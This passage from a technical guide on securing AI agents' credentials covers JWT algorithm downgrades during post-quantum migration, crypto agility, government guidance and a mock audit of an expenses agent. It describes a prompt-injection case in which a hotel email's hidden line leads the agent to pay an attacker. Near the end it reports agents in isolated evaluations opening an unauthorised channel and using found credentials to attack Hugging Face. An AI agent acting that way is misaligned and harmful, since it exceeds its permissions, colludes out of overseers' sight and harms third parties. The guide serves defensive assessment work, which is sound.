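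Some steps depend on other companies. The supplier checks tokens from Ana's employer with its own software, and the employer can't control when that software is upgraded. Until then, the expenses agent can still work with the supplier, but the issuer has to keep an RSA key for those tokens. That key should have its own issuer identifier, so the employer's internal services can reject tokens signed with it.

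### How accepting two algorithms permits a downgrade

Between steps 3 and 6, the finance service accepts both algorithms, and it is only as secure as the weaker one. Suppose the issuer has switched to ML-DSA, and an attacker who can break RSA wants to file a false claim:

1. The attacker downloads the issuer's old RSA public key and calculates the private key.
2. They write a token for Ana with "alg" set to "RS256" and "kid" set to the old key.
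3. They sign it with the private key.
4. The finance service finds RS256 on its list and the old key among those it accepts, tests the signature and lets the attacker in.

This does not involve the new ML-DSA key. The sender of a JWT chooses the algorithm alone, whereas the two sides of a TLS connection negotiate it and can detect interference.

The company can't always solve this by dropping RS256 everywhere. Suppose the supplier's booking agent sends refund notices to the finance service with RS256 tokens from the supplier's own issuer. If the finance service has one list of algorithms for all issuers, the supplier's delay keeps the attack on Ana's issuer possible. A separate list for each issuer prevents it:

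```
{
  "https://login.example.com/": {
    "algorithms": ["ML-DSA-44"]
  },
  "https://login.supplier.example/": {
    "algorithms": ["RS256"]
  }
}
```

The service reads the issuer's name from the token, looks up that issuer's list of accepted algorithms in its own settings and rejects a token signed with any other algorithm. The forged token names Ana's issuer, whose list doesn't include RS256, so the service rejects it. An attacker could still forge tokens from the supplier, which is a reason to limit those tokens to submitting refund notices.

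The list and the keys must not come from the token or from a file that an attacker could replace. The finance service downloads the issuer's public keys over a connection that probably still relies on an RSA or elliptic-curve certificate. An attacker who could break that certificate and redirect traffic could supply their own ML-DSA key, and the service would accept it because ML-DSA is on the list. Until the company has replaced its certificates, it can store the thumbprint of the issuer's ML-DSA key in the service's settings and check each downloaded key against it.

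It also helps to put an end date for RS256 in the settings, because temporary exceptions tend to last. Until that date, the company should watch the log for RS256 tokens that arrive after the issuer's last genuine one has expired, just as it watches for tokens that refer to a retired key.

### HAWK and changing algorithms quickly

HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme that would have suited agents well. Its signatures were 555 bytes, or 740 characters in a JWT, and in Cloudflare's comparison it signed four times as fast as ML-DSA-44. In May 2026, NIST moved it into the third round of its search for additional signature schemes.

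On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack while working with one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that this took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, and that expert reviewers had missed the weakness for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the attack did not affect other NIST standards (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*).

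Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no one had to replace it in a hurry. In that sense the review process worked, as it did when researchers broke SIKE, a key-exchange candidate, in 2022. But a day is very little time to react, and a company that had built HAWK into its agents that summer would have had to choose between keeping a weakened scheme and making an emergency change to every service that checked its tokens.

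ML-DSA is in a much stronger position. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the November results don't break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the current standards, because far smaller quantum computers would break the old ones. It thinks Anthropic's lattice attack will probably improve in the near future, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. Anthropic says the work lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices ML-DSA uses.

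Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace algorithms without disrupting operations. NIST's white paper on the subject, CSWP 39, covers protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure. It recommends that applications call cryptographic functions through a common programming interface, so that changing an algorithm doesn't require rewriting each application. For the finance service, this means keeping its algorithm list in a settings file and its signature checks in a library that the company can update. If a service has RS256 written into its code, changing the algorithm requires a new release and may require a developer who knows the code.

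The company can measure its agility with a drill. It switches the issuer in its test environment to a different algorithm without warning and times how long it is before the expenses agent can file a claim again. The drill will probably reveal a gateway or an old library that the inventory missed.

It should also reveal whether the company has anything to switch to. If someone broke ML-DSA before large quantum computers existed, the issuer could return to RS256 or ES256, as long as the unnamed weaknesses announced in December didn't affect them. If the break came after large quantum computers existed, SLH-DSA would be the only finished NIST standard left for general-purpose signatures, and tokens signed with it don't fit in an 8 KB header. Reference tokens would fit, because their size doesn't depend on the algorithm. Setting up the lookup service for them in advance would therefore be sensible,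 even if the agents normally use signed tokens.

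## Judging a deployment against government guidance

An auditor or a large customer may want evidence that Ana's company handles its agent's credentials well. They can compare the company's practices with government documents, but most of these cover tokens or logins in general, and most of the binding requirements apply to US federal agencies. An assessor must check whether each document binds the company before treating a gap as a violation.

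### Which documents bind whom

| Document | Status | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control IA-13 in NIST SP 800-53 | In the catalogue since November 2023 | US federal agencies and those who run systems for them | Binding on a federal system whose security plan includes it |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Final since July 2025 | US federal agencies with online services | Binding on agencies, voluntary for others |
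| NIST IR 8587 | Final since 15 September 2026 | US federal agencies and cloud providers | Voluntary, unless a policy or an agreement makes it mandatory |
| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Published 1 May 2026 | Anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents | Voluntary |
| NIST's ten design tenets | Published 27 October 2026 | Companies and standards bodies | None, as they are a blog post |

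**IA-13** is a control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security requirements from which an organisation selects for each of its systems. It requires organisations to use identity providers and authorization servers to manage the identities and access rights of users, devices and "non-person entities". Agents belong to the last group, although the control doesn't name them. Three enhancements also require the organisation to protect the keys behind its tokens, verify each token's source and integrity before granting access, and issue, refresh, revoke and limit tokens under its own policy. IA-13 sets no maximum token lifetime, so a company whose policy allows week-long tokens could still comply.

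IR 8587 supplies much of the missing detail. It stems from a January 2025 executive order. *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance Show Continued Focus on Cloud Services*, from Wiley Connect, explains that a second order in June 2025 kept the requirement that NIST write guidelines on access tokens and keys at cloud providers. MeriTalk reports that after nearly 250 public comments, NIST added high-level advice on AI and post-quantum migration to the final version. According to Mascellino, IR 8587 covers the signed tokens agents use but not the wider risks of giving agents access, for which guidelines are still in development.

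The final version of IR 8587 differs from the December 2025 draft on matters such as how long a signing key may last, so an assessor should ask any supplier that says it follows IR 8587 which version it means. Help Net Security notes that credentials without asymmetric signatures fall outside the report's main scope. The API key that Ana's agent uses to pay for its language model is one of these, so a company could follow the whole report and still leave that key in a readable file.

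The **SP 800-63-4** digital identity guidelines cover how organisations verify people's identities, log them in and accept logins from elsewhere (the federation volume, by Temoshok and colleagues). An assessor can use them to judge whether Ana's login at 08:40 was strong enough. A passkey can meet the second of their three authentication levels. The guidelines don't cover authentication between machines, so they give no level for the agent.

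**The May guidance** is the only one of the four final documents written specifically for agents. CISA (2026) issued it with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), its intended readers include companies that only operate an agent, like Ana's employer. Its advice on credentials is mostly established practice. It recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, short-lived credentials and no more privileges than it needs, and that a person approve high-impact actions.

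The guidance goes further on chains of agents. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorization software company Permit.io, lists hidden delegation, agents that start subagents, and logs too scattered for anyone to reconstruct what caused an action. The post's title overstates the guidance, which requires nothing.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST has begun to address agents directly through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products. The NCCoE's project on agents began with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's central question is how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents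 that act in company systems with little supervision.

The paper proposed using existing standards. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* lists the Model Context Protocol, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM among the candidates. The paper also covered tracking where an agent's prompts and data come from, which would help against the hotel email with the hidden account number. It excluded external agents from untrusted sources, though NIST might add them later. If the project keeps that limit, its results will help Ana's company manage its own agent more than they will help a travel site deal with a stranger's agent.

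According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo said the paper received about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He added that standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts such work.

Some of the responses are useful to an assessor even though they come from companies that sell identity products. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) presents the view of 1Password, a password manager company, that agent identity is several problems, including identification, attestation, enrolment and authentication. A company can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Ana's company could attest the agent's software every hour but have no record of who approved the agent. SpruceID wants each agent's chain of delegation to lead back to a responsible legal person. An assessor can test this by picking a running agent and asking for that person's name.

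On 27 August, NIST published the first post in a series based on these comments and on talks with companies. In it, NIST warns against shared or long-lived credentials, broad access, local user accounts and too much reliance on human approval. It also recommends that organisations preparing for agents first compare their existing identity practices with current standards. Ana's company should therefore start its assessment with the login service and its old service accounts, because the agent will inherit their weaknesses.

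NIST then published a summary of the responses. In September it planned a demonstration in software development, where agents already hold powerful credentials for changing and releasing code. It could show how to separate an agent's identity from its developer's, but it would probably reveal less about an agent like Ana's, which reads mail from strangers and deals with another company.

NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, says the centre will publish material and review feedback continuously instead of setting a fixed comment period, so an assessor should record the date of any project material used as a criterion. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which US agencies must now use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026. The term covers the same systems as "AI", including Ana's expenses agent. Anyone looking for current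 US guidance needs to search for both terms.

### The ten design tenets

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out the project's starting principles on 27 October, together with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The ten tenets cover agents in companies and those that consumers use. Biometric Update summarises their main demands, which for Ana's agent would mean the following:

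| Demand | At Ana's company |
|---|---|
| An agent is an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for | The finance log names the expenses agent as well as Ana |
| Its actions lead back to whoever launched it | The record of instance `7f3a` leads to Ana's request at 09:00 |
| Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent can file one claim, for fifteen minutes, and the company can stop it sooner |
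| People take part when more is at stake | Ana approves a payment to an unfamiliar account |
| What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to try | The model proposes a claim, and rules outside the model allow or refuse it |
| A tamper-evident record, which the agent can't alter, shows what it did | The broker writes the log to storage where the agent has no account |

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of tenets: delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. With the hotel email that contained a hidden line, delegation and least privilege alone would show the finance service whose claim it was and cap the loss at 450 euros, but the attacker would still get the money. The company also needs a fixed rule outside the model that refuses the wrong payee.

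NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", so an assessor cannot accept a model's good score on a prompt injection test as sufficient evidence. The company should still run such tests, but it also has to show what happens when the model fails one.

How strictly to apply each tenet depends on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can reach. An agent that only looks up the travel policy might not need a person's approval for anything. The tenets will guide NIST's demonstrations, and the centre plans to publish a practice guide afterwards in its SP 1800 series, with example designs and build details. Until then, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether a deployment meets a tenet, particularly since NIST accepts that today's technology can't fully meet all of them.

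National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October for incidents in the training and evaluation of agents. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026), who co-founded a security company, objects that the monitoring layers in these practices omit identity.

### What other governments ask

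The UK and Australia helped write the May guidance, so a company that follows it already meets much of what their cybersecurity agencies advise on agents. The UK also published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. It says an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that developers and operators should assess the risk of those permissions. Ana's company could meet this with a short written justification for each of the agent's scopes.

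Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department that is responsible for it. An agent acting for a person should not have more permissions than that person. These recommendations resemble NIST's approach, so one set of records could probably serve for both.

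The EU relies more on binding law, but the main laws don't specify how to protect an agent's tokens. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk for personal data, including the contents of Ana's mailbox. The AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, but an expenses agent probably isn't one. A more specific 2024 regulation under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires cloud providers, online marketplaces and certain other digital businesses to give systems and their users unique identities, oversee those identities and log how they manage them. These duties may apply to the supplier if it runs a large online travel marketplace in the EU, even when they don't apply to Ana's employer.

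### A table for assessors

The next table combines the US requirements that matter most for an agent's credentials. Ana's company is private, so they are voluntary unless it runs systems for the US government or has accepted them in a contract.

| Requirement | Source | Force | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer manages the agent's identity | IA-13 | Binding on federal systems that include it | The agent's registration and owner, and a list of services it reaches with other credentials |
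| The issuer's signing key is isolated and replaced on time | IA-13, IR 8587 | IA-13 as above; IR 8587 voluntary | Where the key is, who can request signatures, and the dates of the last two replacements |
| Services verify every token | IA-13, IR 8587 | As above | The results of a test with ten faulty tokens |
| Tokens are short-lived and meant for one service | IA-13, IR 8587 | As above | A decoded sample from every issuer the agent uses, including suppliers' issuers |
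| The company can revoke access | IA-13, IR 8587 | As above | A timed drill that ends with an attempt to use each old token |
| The person logs in securely | SP 800-63-4 | Binding on agencies | The login policy and the record of one login |
| An agreement supports each federation | SP 800-63-4, IR 8587 | SP 800-63-4 binding on agencies; IR 8587 voluntary | The signed agreement and any terms on agents |
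| The agent's identity is distinct from the user's | Tenets, May guidance | No binding force | The log of a claim by Ana and one by her agent |
| Access is no wider than the task | Tenets, May guidance | No binding force | Permissions granted in the last month next to those the agent used |
| A person decides when the stakes are high | Tenets, May guidance | No binding force | The exact approval screen, and how many planted false claims people approved |
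| Fixed rules outside the model decide on access | Tenets | No binding force | The rules, and a replay of a malicious email with the model's defences switched off |
| The agent can't alter its log | Tenets | No binding force | An attempt to delete an entry from the agent's own account |
| Someone can trace an action through a chain of agents | May guidance | Voluntary | One transaction, reconstructed from the logs of every company involved |

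Most of this evidence comes from tests or live records. A policy may require all tokens to expire within an hour, but an assessor has to sample issued tokens to find an application that someone exempted two years ago.

The company may not hold all the evidence. According to Help Net Security, IR 8587 divides the work when the login service runs in a provider's cloud. The provider secures the service, protects the signing keys and issues the tokens, while the customer configures the service and reviews permissions. Under this arrangement, the assessor should ask the provider about the signing key and Ana's company about the agent's scopes. Both need to take part in the revocation drill.

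IR 8587 also recommends watching for changes to permissions and configurations. This matters for agents because an administrator can make a harmless agent dangerous by adding a single scope. The assessor could ask to see the last such change and proof that someone other than the person who made it noticed it.

### Ana's agent under assessment

Suppose an assessor visits the company a week after the agent filed the 412-euro claim naming the attacker's account as payee. The company runs its own issuer and follows most of the advice on tokens, but the supplier's issuer gives the agent access tokens that last 24 hours. Nobody has written a rule about payees, and the agent's storage still contains a refresh token from Ana's previous trip.

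| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity managed by the issuer | The agent is registered, and the finance systems team owns it | Pass |
| Signing key | It is in a hardware module, and the company replaced it on 1 December | Pass |
| Token checks | The finance service rejects all ten faulty tokens | Pass |
| Lifetime and audience | The finance token lasts fifteen minutes, but the supplier's far exceeds the one-hour limit in IR 8587 | Fail |
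| Revocation | The old refresh token still works | Fail |
| Ana's login | She used a passkey | Pass |
| Federation agreement | It covers employees' logins but doesn't mention agents | Pass for Ana, no standard for the agent's terms |
| Distinct identity | The log names the agent and Ana | Pass |
| Minimal access | The agent could enter any payee | Fail |
| Human decision | The log shows no approval for an unfamiliar account | Fail |
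| Rules outside the model | The finance service enforces the scope, but no rule covers payees | Fail |
| Protected log | The agent's account can't delete entries | Pass |
| Trace across companies | The supplier's log names the registered program but not the subagent that called it | No common standard |

The agent passes about half of the requirements, but that total is a poor measure of its security. The finance token used for the bad payment met every requirement for tokens in IA-13 and IR 8587. The payment went through because of failures involving payees and approval, for which the assessor can cite only the tenets and the May guidance. A company that wanted to do well in an audit as cheaply as possible could concentrate on the binding documents and remain vulnerable to the same attack.

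The company should therefore fix the payee rule first, although no document in the table obliges it to. It can cancel the old refresh token the same day, since that takes only minutes. The supplier's 24-hour token will take longer, because the supplier is free to ignore IR 8587. If Ana's company writes the one-hour limit into their agreement, the limit becomes binding between the two companies. Biometric Update mentions agreements as one way the report can become mandatory.

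If Ana's employer were a US federal agency, it would have to follow SP 800-63-4, and IA-13 too if the system's security plan included it. The working refresh token could then violate a binding control instead of voluntary advice. The missing payee rule might also breach SP 800-53's general requirements for least privilege, but an assessor would have to argue that from text that doesn't mention agents.

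### Where no standard helps yet

The assessor can't grade Ana's agent on whether a claim matches what she wanted, because no standard defines how to record her intention or compare an action with it. A commenter on NIST's August post describes a related problem, in which people authorize a task at one moment and the agent then switches tools, delegates work or finds another route to the goal. Each step can be valid even when the task as a whole no longer matches the original permission. For now, the assessor can only judge the company's own method, for example by comparing twenty claims with the requests that led to them.

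There is also no standard way to issue an agent its credentials. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, found this gap when it tried to extend its risk framework to agents. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the group had to write a separate framework. It includes "identity drift", in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust stays the same. No standard sets the tests an agent must pass after a change of model, so Ana's company could make its own rule to stop the agent from spending after every change until someone has repeated the tests.

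The same article describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity evaluations, set up an unauthorised communication channel. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to METR's investigation, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. An assessor who checks only the tokens a company has given its agent would miss any credentials the agent might find. It is therefore worth searching every file and system the agent can read for keys and passwords, including those belonging to other companies.

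Another gap appears when several companies' agents work together. A commenter from the identity company Hushmesh argues that an agent inherits the trust problems of whoever runs it, including problems with the operator's administrators and key management, and that these accumulate as agents combine. Hushmesh sells an alternative, but the problem is real. When the supplier's booking agent calls an airline, Ana's company depends on the airline's security but has no contract with the airline or right to inspect it. An assessor can at least ask the supplier which other companies its agent calls.

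The technical documents also don't establish who pays for a mistake. At the Authenticate 2026 conference, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that current legal protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents comes from credit card rules, Biometric Update reports. Those rules might help Ana if her personal agent booked the wrong hotel with her card. They wouldn't cover the false expense claim, because her employer paid it by bank transfer. Legislators and courts developed the extensive law on acting for others with human representatives, such as estate agents, in mind. Rinearson expects that trust in agents will eventually need regulation as well as protocols. Until then, the assessor should check whether the company's contracts and insurance cover a loss that its own agent caused with a valid token.
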